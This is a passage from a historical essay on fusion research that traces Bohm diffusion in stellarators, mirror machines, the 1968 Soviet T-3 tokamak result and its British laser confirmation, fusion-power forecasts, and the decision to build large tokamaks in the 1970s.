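With the temperature T in electronvolts and the magnetic field B in tesla, Bohm's formula gives a diffusion coefficient D = T/(16B) square metres per second. For a reactor plasma 1 metre in radius, at 5 tesla and 10 keV, D is 125 square metres per second, about ten million times the classical figure for particles. A rough estimate of the confinement time, the radius squared divided by D, is 8 milliseconds, but a cylinder that loses plasma all round its edge empties about 5.8 times faster, in about 1.4 milliseconds.

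Confining the plasma for one second would require a radius of 27 metres, and confining it for the three and a half seconds that a reactor needs at this density would require 50 metres. Even the 27-metre plasma, bent into a ring of ordinary proportions, would release about 900 gigawatts of fusion power, as much heat as 300 large nuclear reactors produce.

Heating the plasma would not help either. The confinement time falls in proportion to the temperature, so the temperature cancels out of the triple product, which comes to

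nTτ ≈ 0.0028 × n a² B

in keV seconds per cubic metre. For the 1-metre plasma this is about 1.4×10¹⁸, some two thousand times too small for ignition at any temperature. Only a denser plasma, a bigger machine or a stronger magnet could raise it.

### Measurements at Princeton

Spitzer knew of Bohm's result when he invented the stellarator. In July 1951, eight days after his first paper on the machine, he finished another on the oscillations that might spoil it. Stix quotes his remark that, with so many particles and so few collisions, "almost any type of behavior would not be too surprising". Model D, the power plant his group designed in 1954, nevertheless assumed good confinement. It was to have a tube 67 centimetres in radius and 165 metres long, with 20,000 tons of copper in its magnets. At 5 tesla and 10 keV, its very dense plasma would have needed to hold its heat for about 0.13 seconds,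 whereas Bohm's formula gives 0.6 milliseconds.

The B-3 stellarator, which began operating in 1958, had a tube 2.5 centimetres in radius and 4.7 metres long, and a magnetic field of up to 4 tesla. It lost plasma at about three times the Bohm rate under a wide range of conditions, and never held it for more than a few tens of microseconds. Researchers added corkscrew windings to suppress large instabilities, but the plasma escaped just as fast.

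Model C, the $34 million machine that Ellis had expected to demonstrate thermonuclear reactions, started up in 1961, about two years late. It was shaped like a racetrack, 12 metres around, with a plasma 5 to 7.5 centimetres in radius and a magnetic field that was usually 3.5 tesla. In many experiments, its confinement time rose in proportion to the field and fell in proportion to the electron temperature, as Bohm's formula predicts. For a plasma 5 centimetres in radius at 50 eV, the formula gives about half a millisecond, while collisions alone would have allowed a second or more. Ellis had been right that a wider plasma would last longer, but losses grew with temperature, so size alone could not bring Model C close to the conditions a reactor needs.

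Bohm diffusion also made the plasma hard to heat. The heat stored in a plasma is proportional to its temperature, and how long it holds that heat is inversely proportional to its temperature, so the power needed to replace the loss grows as the square of the temperature. Keeping a plasma at 10 keV instead of 50 eV, in the same machine at the same density, would take 40,000 times the power.

The Princeton group had an excellent heater, a 4-megawatt radio transmitter tuned to the frequency at which ions circle in the magnetic field. In 1965 it heated some ions to 9 keV, but these were a minority trapped in one part of the machine. The average ion temperature of the whole plasma did not reach 400 eV until 1969.

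Spitzer had also thought of the tokamak. In a January 1952 paper he described the same arrangement of fields and rejected it for much the same reasons Western physicists later gave when they heard of the Soviet machine. In 1956 Stix and Richard Palladino rearranged their B-64 stellarator into a flat racetrack in which only the plasma current twisted the magnetic field, and reported ions above 100 eV. Stix calls it America's first tokamak, but Princeton continued with stellarators.

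### The search for a cause

Physicists suspected the heating current early on, because it can drive instabilities. However, Model C's plasma also escaped at about the Bohm rate when radio waves heated it. They also suspected the magnetic field. Small errors in the coils can break the nested magnetic surfaces into "islands", closed loops of field that let particles cross from one depth to another. Late in Model C's life, the physicists traced its field lines with an electron beam that went round the machine many times. They found large islands only when they deliberately distorted the field, so islands could not explain the normal losses.

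That left instabilities too small to see from outside. The best candidate was the drift wave, which starts from a slight ripple in the density. Electrons run along the field lines out of the denser patches, leaving them positively charged. The electric fields between dense and thin patches, acting with the magnetic field, push plasma outwards on one side of each dense patch and inwards on the other. The outward flow brings denser plasma from nearer the centre, so the pattern moves sideways round the machine.

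If the electrons respond instantly, the ripple travels without growing. If collisions delay them, the outward flow shifts towards the dense patches and the inward flow towards the thin ones, so more plasma leaves than returns and the ripple grows. Its energy comes from the difference in density between centre and edge, which every confined plasma must have.

Testing this in a stellarator was nearly hopeless. Harold Grad, a theorist at New York University, thought nobody understood the losses because too many effects of similar size were competing. *Properties and Phenomena* (Weisel, 2008) describes how some experimenters turned to simpler machines. In 1960 Nathan Rynn and Nicola D'Angelo at Princeton built the first "Q-machine", in which caesium or potassium atoms lose an electron when they touch a hot tungsten plate, forming a quiet, cool plasma in a straight tube. Spitzer had asked for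 something similar in 1951, a plasma made by a method that did not itself cause instabilities.

Francis Chen left the stellarator to work on machines of this kind, and later said he thought Spitzer had never forgiven him. In 1965 he and David Mosher ran a large current through an aluminium core in the middle of a potassium plasma. This gave the magnetic field a twist that changed with depth, known as shear, as the stellarator's corkscrew windings did. The drift waves died away, but increasing the shear further improved confinement in a way that had nothing to do with the waves. Drift waves therefore did not account for the whole leak.

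Theorists made faster progress. In 1965 and 1966 the new International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste brought Soviet and Western plasma theorists together for most of a year, under Marshall Rosenbluth and Roald Sagdeev. They studied drift instabilities driven by temperature differences and showed how small irregularities in a magnetic field can create overlapping islands that destroy the magnetic surfaces. Sagdeev and his colleague Albert Galeev later calculated how the curvature of a ring-shaped plasma increases the leakage caused by collisions, an effect now called neoclassical diffusion.

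None of this produced a reliable estimate of the losses. Boris Kadomtsev (1967), in *Plasma Instability and Controlled Thermonuclear Reactions*, wrote that instability had ended hopes of a quick solution and had shown how little physicists knew about plasma. His own formula for the heat loss from drift instabilities was accurate only to within a factor of ten. Artsimovich (1967), in *The Prospects of Investigations of the Problem of Controlled Nuclear Fusion*, proposed a rule of the "admissible three", under which physicists should attach no meaning to a disagreement between theory and experiment of less than a factor of three.

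### Ioffe's magnetic well

Mirror machines had a better-understood problem, the flute instability. Artsimovich wrote that a hot-ion plasma in a simple mirror lasted no more than a few dozen microseconds once its density passed about 10¹⁴ ions per cubic metre, a millionth of what a reactor needs.

Mikhail Ioffe's group carried out the Moscow experiment with extra conductors that Artsimovich had described at Salzburg. The field of a simple mirror weakens towards the sides. The group added current-carrying bars along the machine, so that the combined field was weakest in the middle and grew stronger in every direction. Moving the plasma sideways then required energy, and the instability disappeared. Physicists call this arrangement a magnetic well, or minimum-B. An American had suggested the idea in 1958, but Ioffe was the first to test it conclusively.

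By 1964 Ioffe's group had a better machine, PR-5, which held ions of 3 to 4 keV for about a tenth of a second at densities of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ per cubic metre. Laboratories in several countries copied the method.

The success did not extend to higher densities. Artsimovich reported that above about 10¹⁶ ions per cubic metre, nobody had kept ions for longer than several dozen microseconds, even with a well. A mirror cannot hold particles that move nearly straight along the field, so the remaining plasma always has too few ions with little sideways motion. Rosenbluth and Richard Post calculated that this imbalance feeds waves that throw ions out of the ends about as fast as they could fly there unhindered. They called this the loss-cone instability. At reactor density and 5 tesla, it would limit the size of a stable plasma to 100 to 150 times the radius of an ion's orbit, which is less than 2 metres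 for deuterium at 100 keV.

A mirror reactor had almost no margin for such losses. By Artsimovich's figures, if ions escaped twice as fast as in a perfectly stable plasma, the plant would have to recover about 80 per cent of the energy they carried away to break even. At three times the ideal rate, it would have to recover more than 90 per cent. He advised against building larger mirrors for the time being.

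In September 1967 Artsimovich gave the IAEA's General Conference a more cheerful account. According to the summary in the IAEA's *Present State of Controlled Nuclear Fusion Research*, he said that mirror research had gone "about a half of the road" to its goal. Its results were five orders of magnitude short of what a reactor needed, but a few years earlier they had been tens of thousands of times lower than that. He was therefore measuring progress in powers of ten, which is a poor guide to how long the rest would take. He added that nobody knew what difficulties the second half would bring.

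A ring cannot have a true magnetic well, because its field lines must curve the wrong way somewhere. Theorists found that a field that strengthens outwards on average is enough for stability, provided that particles pass quickly between the good and bad stretches. This "average minimum-B", which Model C lacked, became the main hope for ring-shaped machines.

### Reviews without a timetable

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which paid for most American fusion research, reviewed the programme twice in the early 1960s. *AEC Policy and Action Paper on Controlled Thermonuclear Research* (Bishop, Dean and Post, 2011) reprints both reviews with the policy paper that the commission sent to Congress in June 1966.

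In 1962 a group of advisers under Philip Abelson recommended vigorous support for fusion research, but they were not certain that anyone could solve the stability problem. No theorist had found an instability that made confinement impossible, they wrote, though the subject was too complicated for this to prove much. They gave Princeton three years to produce a plasma at around 1 keV or more, with a pressure at least 1 per cent of the magnetic field's, or close Model C. At 1 keV and 3.5 tesla that meant a density of about 1.5×10²⁰ ions per cubic metre. By the Bohm formula such a plasma would have lasted about 25 microseconds and taken several hundred megawatts to keep hot.

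The three years ended in 1965 without such a plasma. That September, the IAEA held its second fusion conference at Culham in England. In *Experimental Plasmas*, Spitzer counted 200 physicists from 25 countries and about 70 experimental papers, and judged that theory and experiment were much more closely connected than in the early years. The delegates still did not know whether fusion power was attainable.

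A new panel was reviewing the American programme at the time. Its chairman, Samuel Allison, fell ill at Culham and died eight days later, and Raymond Herb replaced him. The panel called Model C the most valuable machine in the world for studying confinement in a ring, although its loss of plasma was still "anomalously high" for reasons nobody understood. It wanted Princeton to rebuild the machine with an average magnetic well. The list of known instabilities was still growing, but more slowly, and the panel thought the prospects of conquering them "excellent" given enough time and attention.

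The panel was more worried about money. The AEC's fusion budget had hardly changed in four years while other countries' programmes grew. The panel estimated that the American share of the world's effort had fallen from nearly half to a fifth. It asked for a national fusion centre and twice as many scientists within about five years. The AEC declined to build the centre for the moment and proposed increases of 15 per cent a year for five years, plus $3 to $4 million a year for new machines.

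Its policy paper gave no date, whereas Post had still written of a few years in his 1956 review. The paper stated that "no definite time-table" was possible even for showing that fusion power was scientifically feasible, but that there was virtually no doubt it would come eventually if this was shown. The AEC's general advisers, commenting on a draft, blamed past delays on pushing too quickly towards power without learning enough about plasma. They also thought that fast breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they burn, had made fusion less urgent.

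Other physicists were equally cautious. Artsimovich said in November 1966 that technical progress could provide the conditions for a tokamak reactor within "several decades" at most, but that nobody yet knew how to heat the plasma enough. Ohkawa and Rostoker saw "no rational way to predict when or whether" fusion power would arrive.

### Whether Bohm's rate was a law of nature

By the mid-1960s some physicists suspected that every ring-shaped plasma must leak at the Bohm rate, and Ohkawa and Rostoker set out the case for this. Experimenters had seen Bohm diffusion across a 4,000-fold range of density, with four kinds of heating and with none. If all ring-shaped plasmas leaked this fast, a reactor would be impractical. Further experiments would also teach physicists little, because they could not isolate any single instability in a plasma that was already fully turbulent.

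Ohkawa and Rostoker did not believe it, and had some evidence from the "octopole" they had built at General Atomic in San Diego. In this ring-shaped machine, four metal hoops inside the plasma carried large currents that produced a strong average magnetic well. The plasma, with electrons at about 10 eV, lasted about ten times the Bohm time, and its voltage fluctuations were several orders of magnitude weaker than in stellarators. Most of the loss was to the rods that held up the hoops, so without them the plasma could have lasted longer. Measurements in a similar machine at the University of Wisconsin implied that the turbulent leak was near the Bohm rate outside the well and about a hundred times slower inside it.

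Wendelstein, a German stellarator, came closer still to the classical rate, with caesium plasma made on a hot tantalum plate. However, that plasma was no hotter than the plate, about 0.2 eV, and a similar experiment in Model C had shown only Bohm diffusion. The only counterexamples with hot plasma came from the Moscow group, which reported that its tokamaks lost energy at as little as a tenth of the Bohm rate. Many Western physicists doubted the group's temperature measurements, which were indirect.

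Artsimovich had already rejected the idea at Salzburg, and he objected more strongly in a 1969 interview with Gloria Lubkin for *Physics Today*. He argued that the stellarator's poor confinement could not be "elevated into a law of nature", because neither theory nor experiment justified doing so. Some machines did better, and others might conceivably do worse.

He was right about the evidence. The measurements covered a wide range of density, but many came from one family of machines at Princeton, whose plasmas were cool and whose magnetic fields had little shear and no magnetic well. Artsimovich had already named these features in his 1966 lecture as possible causes of the losses.

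The theory did not support a law either. If something knocks a particle off its circle ν times a second, and the particle circles at an angular rate ω = eB/m, the diffusion coefficient is

D = (kT/m) × ν/(ν² + ω²)

The particle escapes slowly when knocks are rare, because it mostly stays on its circle, and also when they are very frequent, because it hardly moves between them. The leak is fastest when ν equals ω, and then D = kT/(2eB), eight times Bohm's value. The Bohm rate is therefore not far below the maximum for this kind of random walk. The derivation from turbulence also assumes the strongest plausible fluctuations, so a machine with weaker ones should leak more slowly.

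By the end of 1969 the counterexamples were much stronger. Physics Today's *Cold Octopole and Hot Tokomak Show Long Confinement Times* (1969) reported that Ohkawa had measured classical diffusion in a thin, cold octopole plasma and that a British team had confirmed the Soviet tokamak results.

Doubts about controlled fusion had lasted for most of a decade. According to Caltech's *Controlling the Thermonuclear Fusion Reaction*, an account from the early 1970s, many scientists had wondered whether anyone would ever achieve it. A forecaster in 1966 could choose between two formulas whose predictions for a reactor differed by a factor of millions, and both turned out to be wrong.

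### How the stellarator recovered

Princeton converted its Model C stellarator into a tokamak in 1969, and nobody ever traced the stellarator's losses to a single cause. Research on stellarators continued in Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, and it showed that early designs had several faults. Small errors in their magnetic fields could damage the magnetic surfaces at particular values of the twist. Most also relied on a current to heat the plasma, which introduced the instabilities that the stellarator was supposed to avoid. In 1980 physicists at Garching used particle beams to heat the Wendelstein 7-A stellarator with no net current, and the plasma held its heat better than it had with a current.

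The most serious fault would have become worse as the plasma got hotter. The coils of a stellarator make the field strength rise and fall along each line, and some particles become trapped in the weak stretches. They no longer travel round the tube, so their upward and downward drifts do not cancel, and they simply drift out. At high temperature the resulting leak grows as

D ∝ ε^(3/2) T^(7/2)/(n B² R²)

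where ε measures the depth of the ripples and R is the radius of the ring. Doubling the temperature multiplies the leak by eleven. Model C was too cool to show how bad this could become, so even if its designers had cured the Bohm losses, they would have met another obstacle in a hotter machine.

In the 1980s theorists including Allen Boozer in the United States and Jürgen Nührenberg in Germany found complicated field shapes in which the trapped particles drift in and out by equal amounts. Computers made it possible to design coils for them. Wendelstein 7-X, at Greifswald in Germany, produces such a field with 50 twisted superconducting coils. Its ring has a radius of 5.5 metres, and its plasma is about half a metre in radius. It started up in December 2015, and in its early campaigns it reached an ion temperature of about 3.4 keV, a density of about 8×10¹⁹ per cubic metre and an energy confinement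 time of about 0.2 seconds, at a field of 2.5 tesla. That confinement time is several hundred times what Bohm's formula gives for the same plasma. In 2021 its physicists reported that, in a stellarator with a less carefully shaped field, heat loss from collisions alone would have exceeded the heating power.

Turbulence now causes most of the remaining losses. With electron heating and ordinary gas fuelling, the ion temperature tends not to rise above about 1.5 keV. Firing frozen hydrogen pellets into the centre makes the density more peaked, which weakens the turbulence and lets the ions get hotter.

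In May 2025 the Greifswald team used about 90 pellets to sustain a high triple product for 43 seconds, a record for a magnetic machine at that pulse length. JET, a tokamak with about three times the plasma volume, had come close. In the same campaign the Greifswald team ran a plasma for six minutes with a total heating energy of 1.8 gigajoules. In another experiment they reached an average plasma pressure of 3 per cent of the magnetic pressure by lowering the field to about 70 per cent of its usual strength.

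Tokamaks still have the highest triple products in short pulses. Figures from Wendelstein 7-X's early campaigns give a triple product of about 5×10¹⁹ keV seconds per cubic metre, less than a fiftieth of what ignition needs.

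## The T-3 tokamak result, 1968–1971

While physicists at Princeton tried to explain the losses from Model C, a group at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow kept building tokamaks. In August 1968 Artsimovich announced that one of them, T-3, had held a plasma ten times hotter than any in the Princeton stellarator, for at least ten times as long. Many Western physicists did not believe him. The next year a British team took a laser to Moscow, measured the temperature by a different method and confirmed the Soviet figures.

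### Why a tokamak is more stable than a pinch

A tokamak and a ring-shaped pinch both drive a current through the plasma, and both can have a field from outside coils running the long way round the ring. They differ in how strong that outside field is compared with the current's own. Physicists express this as the safety factor q, the number of times a field line travels round the ring the long way for each turn it makes the short way. For a plasma with a circular cross-section, the value at the edge is

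q = aB/(RB_θ) = 2πa²B/(μ₀RI)

where the symbols are the same as before. The second form is the largest current that the Kruskal–Shafranov limit allows, divided by the actual current. A plasma exactly at the limit has q = 1.

T-3 had a ring radius of 1 metre and a plasma radius of about 15 centimetres. With an outside field of 2.5 tesla, the plasma reaches the limit at about 280,000 amperes, and a current of 90,000 amperes gives a q of about 3. At 90,000 amperes, the outside field is about twenty times as strong as the current's own field. A kink has to bend the outside field, and the current's field, which drives the kink, has too little energy to do that. ZETA, with its weak outside field, had a q far below 1.

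In practice, operators usually keep q at the edge at about 3 or higher, because a value slightly above 1 is not enough. Kinks that take two or three trips round the ring to make one turn the short way can grow when q at the edge is a little below 2 or 3. The current is also denser in the hot centre of the plasma, so q is lower there than at the edge. A tokamak's field has shear, because q changes with depth, and when q is above 1 the field also has the average magnetic well that Model C lacked.

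### The road to T-3

T-3 was nearly cancelled before it was finished. Spitzer's stellarator had impressed Kurchatov at the Geneva conference in 1958, and he pressed Yavlinskii to build one instead. Yavlinskii asked two theorists, Shafranov and Stanislav Braginskii, to compare the machines. According to Shafranov and colleagues, the theorists argued that a tokamak could have a fatter tube than a stellarator of the same length, so the walls would disturb the plasma less. They added that a tokamak could carry more current, which was an advantage as long as current was the only way to heat the plasma. These two arguments, neither of which concerned Bohm diffusion, saved the tokamak.

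In January 1958 the two men had tried to deduce from newspaper reports what kind of machine ZETA was, and had wrongly concluded that it resembled a tokamak. Their analysis helped Yavlinskii design T-3.

Smirnov's *Tokamak foundation in USSR/Russia 1950–1990* (2009) describes the machines that preceded T-3. T-1, which started up at the end of 1958, was the first with an all-metal chamber, but it lost most of its heat as ultraviolet light from impurities in the plasma. T-2 had a thin corrugated metal lining that the operators could bake at up to 550 °C to drive off trapped gas, and a diaphragm that kept the current away from the wall. In its stable plasmas, with q above 1, radiation accounted for no more than 30 per cent of the heating power. By 1962 the group had learned to centre the plasma with a small vertical field, which improved performance.

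At the Culham conference in 1965, Artsimovich reported that tokamaks held their heat for almost ten times as long as Bohm's formula predicted. Spitzer, summing up the experiments, replied that a factor of ten did not prove that Bohm diffusion was absent. His caution was reasonable, because Bohm's formula was uncertain by a factor of two or three and the Soviet temperature measurements were indirect.

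American planners then paid tokamaks almost no attention. The 1966 policy paper that Bishop and colleagues reprint lists new or neglected areas of research, some of which other countries were already studying, and sets out plans for the four main laboratories, but neither part mentions the tokamak. The paper describes ring-shaped pinches as "hopelessly unstable", and the advisers of 1962 had written that theory and experiment both showed heating by a current to be unstable. A tokamak looks like a ring-shaped pinch heated by a current. American physicists also thought a stellarator was better for research, because they could change the twist of its field without changing the heating.

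### Novosibirsk, August 1968

The third IAEA fusion conference met from 1 to 7 August 1968 near Novosibirsk in Siberia. According to ITER's *August 1968*, Artsimovich told the delegates that T-3 and a smaller tokamak, TM-3, had reached electron temperatures above 10 million degrees, or close to 1 keV, and held them for 10 to 20 milliseconds. The Princeton stellarator had never exceeded one million degrees or one millisecond.

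The group put T-3's confinement at 30 times the Bohm time. For a plasma 15 centimetres in radius at 500 eV, in a field of 2.5 tesla, Bohm's formula gives about 0.3 milliseconds, so the measured 10 milliseconds is about 30 times as long. Other machines had also exceeded the Bohm time. Gould's *Controlled Fusion*, an article from about 1970, lists about 10 Bohm times for Model C and a British stellarator and 20 for multipoles, the machines with metal hoops inside the plasma, so T-3's lead on this measure was modest. But its plasma was much hotter, and Bohm's formula predicts that a hot plasma will leak faster than a cool one.

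Valery Chuyanov, who then worked on mirror machines at the Kurchatov Institute, later said the group had deliberately announced lower figures than it had measured. Many delegates doubted even these lower figures. Jean Jacquinot, a young French physicist at the time, remembered a heated argument between Artsimovich and Mel Gottlieb, the director of the Princeton laboratory. Gottlieb insisted that the Soviet physicists must have measured runaway electrons. He told Artsimovich to put a wire in the plasma, which would stop the runaways, and watch the temperature drop.

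### The case for runaway electrons

The voltage that drives a tokamak's current pushes electrons along the ring, and collisions slow them down. The drag from collisions is inversely proportional to the square of an electron's speed. An electron moving fast enough therefore gains more speed from the voltage than it loses to collisions, and keeps accelerating until it leaves the plasma.

A few such electrons could make a cool plasma look hot. The Soviet group estimated the electron temperature partly from diamagnetism. A hot plasma pushes the magnetic field aside slightly, and a loop of wire around the vessel picks up the change. This gives the pressure of the whole plasma, and dividing by the density gives an average temperature. If one electron in a hundred had an energy of 75 keV, that 1% would hold as much energy as all the electrons in a plasma at 500 eV.

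The confinement time depended on the same measurement, because it is the stored energy divided by the heating power. If the true temperature was a tenth of the reported value, the confinement time was also overstated tenfold, and T-3 confined its plasma as poorly as an ordinary machine.

The Moscow group had better evidence for its ion temperature. Occasionally an ion in the plasma takes an electron from a stray neutral atom, becomes neutral and flies straight out through the magnetic field. Physicists from the Ioffe Institute in Leningrad measured the energies of these escaping atoms and found the spread expected of a gas at a single temperature. The group reported an ion temperature of 420 eV at Novosibirsk. Some physicists thought that too high, so the group also counted the neutrons from deuterium plasmas, which implied about 430 eV. *Artsimovich Talks About Controlled-Fusion Research*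 (Tuck and Lubkin, 1969) gives an error of 10 per cent for each method.

After ZETA, neutrons alone would have convinced few people. But T-3's ions kept getting hotter while the current was falling, as they should if they were slowly gaining heat through collisions with electrons. Since the ions had no other source of heat, the electrons had to be at least as hot as the ions. This was good but indirect evidence of the electron temperature.

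### A laser in Moscow

Culham had the instrument for a direct measurement. Hughes (1962), in *A New Method for the Determination of Plasma Electron Temperature and Density*, had proposed shining a laser into a plasma and examining the light scattered by the electrons, which is called Thomson scattering. The light's electric field shakes each electron, which then gives off light in all directions. The electron's motion shifts the colour of that light through the Doppler effect. Because laser light has almost exactly one colour, the shift shows how fast the electrons are moving.

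A ruby laser emits light at 694 nanometres. In a plasma at 1 keV, a typical electron moves at about 6 per cent of the speed of light, and light scattered at right angles spreads about 60 nanometres to either side of that wavelength. At 100 eV the spread is about 19 nanometres. The temperature is proportional to the square of the spread, and the brightness of the scattered light gives the density.

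Runaway electrons could not make a cool plasma look hot in this test, because every electron scatters about the same amount of light, whatever its energy. If one electron in a hundred were a runaway, these electrons would add 1 per cent to the light, most of it far from the laser's wavelength, and would leave the width of the main peak unchanged.

At T-3's density, each centimetre of plasma scatters only about one photon in 75 billion, so the experimenters needed a very powerful pulse and had to keep stray reflections away from the detector.

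Artsimovich offered T-3 to Sebastian Pease, the director of Culham, for an independent test. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* describes the expedition. The team was Nicol Peacock, Peter Wilcock, Mike Forrest, Derek Robinson, who was 27, and a technician, Harry Jones. They arrived in the spring of 1969 with five tonnes of equipment. The UK Atomic Energy Authority's *Mission to Moscow* mentions that the trip needed clearance at the highest level. The team spent months opening the machine to fit windows, setting up benches that would not vibrate and lining up the beam, and their hosts grew impatient.

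By early August they had fired the laser into about 88 plasma pulses, and most of the temperatures were around 10 million degrees. Peacock, Robinson and colleagues, including the Soviet physicist V. V. Sannikov, published the results in *Nature* that November as *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969). They reported temperatures from 100 eV to 1 keV and densities of 1 to 3×10¹⁹ electrons per cubic metre, and found no excess of fast electrons. The laser results agreed with those of other techniques wherever they could compare the two directly. Robinson presented the work that year at a meeting in Dubna, north of Moscow.

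### The switch to tokamaks

Princeton decided at once to turn Model C into a tokamak. Engineers cut into the racetrack-shaped machine, made it circular and added new field coils. *Princeton's Symmetrical Tokamak from Proposal to Plasma in 8 Months* (Bushnell, Grove and Joyce, 1971) describes the work. Fusion Energy Base's *ST* calls the Symmetrical Tokamak (ST) the first American tokamak, although Stix considers the rearranged B-64 the first. ST ran from 1970 to 1974 and soon matched T-3's results. Laboratories elsewhere in the United States and in France, Germany and Japan also took up tokamaks, and several American and European laboratories ended other lines of research to do so.

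T-3 was still far from a reactor. Artsimovich's figures in the spring of 1969 were an ion temperature of 0.5 keV, a density of 5×10¹⁹ per cubic metre and a confinement time of 20 milliseconds. They give a triple product of 5×10¹⁷ keV seconds per cubic metre, and ignition requires one nearly 6,000 times higher.

By then he also put confinement at 100 Bohm times, and many physicists thought a reactor would need between 100 and 1,000. Gould thought 1,000 would "easily suffice" and that it was in sight. By Bohm's formula, a plasma at 10 keV and 5 tesla needs about 2,500 Bohm times to hold its heat for 3.5 seconds if its radius is 1 metre, and about 1,000 if it is 1.6 metres.

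These multiples were a poor guide to a reactor. A machine that achieves 100 Bohm times at 0.5 keV will achieve 100 at 10 keV only if its losses grow with temperature as Bohm's formula predicts. According to Smirnov, the main finding of the Soviet experiments was that tokamak confinement did not get worse as the plasma got hotter. If that remained true at reactor temperatures, T-3 was closer to its goal than the multiples suggested. But only the current heated T-3's plasma, and Artsimovich told Lubkin that a current could not heat a plasma beyond several keV. He called new methods of heating the main problem for the future and suggested radio waves or beams of fast neutral atoms. Nobody knew how well a tokamak would hold its heat when most of that heat came from outside.

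### Forecasts before and after

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| June 1966 | AEC policy paper | No definite timetable possible, even for showing that fusion power is feasible |
| February 1968 | A scientist quoted in *Science News* | Full-scale development could begin within five years; the headline promised power within 30 |
| About 1970 | Gould | Fusion likely to be producing electricity by the end of the century |
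| October 1971 | Post | First uses in the 1980s, "in full swing by 1990" |
| Early 1970s | Gould, as head of the AEC's fusion research | Feasibility within five years if funded; a demonstration plant in the mid-1990s at the earliest |

The 1968 forecast, which Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints in part, came out six months before the Novosibirsk conference. It put fusion power in about 1998, almost the same date that Gould gave after the British measurements. The T-3 results barely changed the most common date, but they gave physicists a reason to believe it. The AEC had refused to give a timetable in 1966, but its head of fusion research offered one a few years later.

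Post brought his date forward the most. In *Fusion* (1971), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he called his predictions those of an optimist and admitted that optimism had made fusion researchers celebrate too soon in the past. His dates depended on a growing budget and on five more years of success in confinement research. He also counted on designers being able to make a ring-shaped plasma bigger if it leaked faster than theory predicted. He thought even a tenfold shortfall in confinement would not be a worry, although the plasma would need about thirty times the volume.

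Post wrote that T-3's confinement time was within a factor of three of what collisions alone would allow in a ring-shaped plasma. Smirnov reports that tokamak electrons lost heat tens of times faster than collision theory predicted. Both can be true, since the ions came close to the theory and the electrons did not, but Post left out the electrons' excess heat loss, which nobody could explain.

Gould's later forecast, in Caltech's *Fusion Energy*, was more cautious and included cost estimates. With luck, a machine might reach breakeven by 1980, but he did not expect fusion to contribute much to the power supply before 2000. Even a modest programme would require the AEC to double its fusion spending of $32 million a year by 1975 and raise it to $89 million by 1980. A crash programme would cost $237 million a year by 1980.

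The press was less careful about conditions. *New Optimism for Controlled Fusion* appeared in Science News in 1971, and *Nearing Ignition Point in Controlled Fusion* followed in 1972. In *Prospects for fusion power*, Post (1973) also wrote of renewed optimism, and of "a clearer sense of direction", which more fairly describes what T-3 had given the field.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

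Part of the result was predictable. Kruskal and Shafranov had calculated in the 1950s that a plasma with q above 1 would not suffer the worst kink instability, and by 1961 the results of Soviet experiments were consistent with this. A forecaster who trusted this work could have expected tokamaks to avoid the violent break-up that had ruined the pinches.

The slow leak was much harder to predict. Results reported at Salzburg in 1961 showed tokamaks losing plasma at close to the Bohm rate, and Artsimovich suspected that the heating current was to blame. If he was right, tokamaks should have done worse than stellarators, because they cannot work without a large current. Physicists could not settle the question from theory. Gould wrote in about 1970 that nobody yet understood why tokamaks did so well, and Smirnov wrote almost forty years later that physicists still could not calculate a tokamak's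 losses from first principles.

The best clue before 1968 was the 1965 report at Culham of confinement lasting ten Bohm times. Together with the 1967 octopole results, it should have made forecasters doubt that Bohm's formula applied to every toroidal device, but it gave little reason to expect a hundred Bohm times four years later.

Physicists might have tested the Soviet claim sooner. *List of Refereed Papers by Dr Michael J. Forrest* includes a 1964 *Nature* paper on laser light scattered by a plasma, so Culham was already working on the method when it hosted the 1965 conference. However, much of the group's early work was on theta pinches, whose plasmas are far denser than T-3's and scatter much more light, so the equipment of 1965 might not have been sensitive enough for T-3.

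Artsimovich did not urge others to copy T-3. On a visit to Los Alamos he volunteered a list of priorities for American fusion research, ranking the theta pinch first and leaving out the tokamak. He told Lubkin that if he were advising the AEC, he would recommend waiting one or two years to be "absolutely sure" of what the tokamak results meant. Princeton had its own tokamak running in 1970.

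## Large tokamaks and the loss of confinement under heating, 1972–1997

In the 1970s physicists developed the two methods of auxiliary heating that Artsimovich had suggested, radio waves and beams of fast neutral atoms. The atoms have no charge, so they fly straight through the magnetic field. Inside the plasma each one loses its electron and becomes a fast ion, which is held by the field and heats the rest of the plasma through collisions. Governments agreed to pay for very large tokamaks that depended on this heating before anyone had used much of it on a small one.

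### The decision to build

The oil embargo of 1973 made energy research urgent, and the American fusion budget grew fifteenfold in ten years. According to Meade (2009), in *50 Years of Fusion Research*, construction began in 1976 on the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton, in 1977 on JET in England, in 1978 on JT-60 in Japan and in 1979 on the Soviet T-15. He compares them with the tokamaks that came before:

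| | Earlier tokamaks | The new machines |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma current | 0.3 million amperes | 3 to 7 million amperes |
| Plasma volume | 1 cubic metre | 35 to 100 cubic metres |
| Auxiliary heating | 0.1 megawatts | 20 to 40 megawatts |

Meade calls these very large steps and notes that the designers took them before they had finished the research. The Princeton Large Torus (PLT), which started up in December 1975 and had about a ninth of TFTR's plasma volume, filled part of the gap.

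In 1977 a report in Europhysics News on a meeting at Erice in Sicily listed the arguments for and against building larger tokamaks right away. Supporters argued that a reactor would need a plasma 2 to 3 metres in radius, so physicists might as well face the problems of large systems early. Results from existing tokamaks also suggested that confinement would improve with size. Opponents replied that the formulas predicting this improvement were based on too little data. In particular, nobody could study how confinement changed with temperature until tokamaks with powerful beams were running. According to the report, a demonstration reactor was unlikely before 2000 without a breakthrough in the next five years, and planners should be ready to move the date to 2010 or beyond.

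Princeton's design depended less on confinement than the others did. In 1974 the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL) described TFTR as a "two-component" machine, in which deuterium beams would strike a tritium plasma and many of the beam's ions would fuse before they slowed down. A beam cannot produce net energy from a cold solid target, but hot electrons slow the ions much less than cold ones do, so each ion has longer to fuse. TFTR could therefore produce substantial fusion power even if its plasma lost heat rather quickly.

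### The trapped-ion instability

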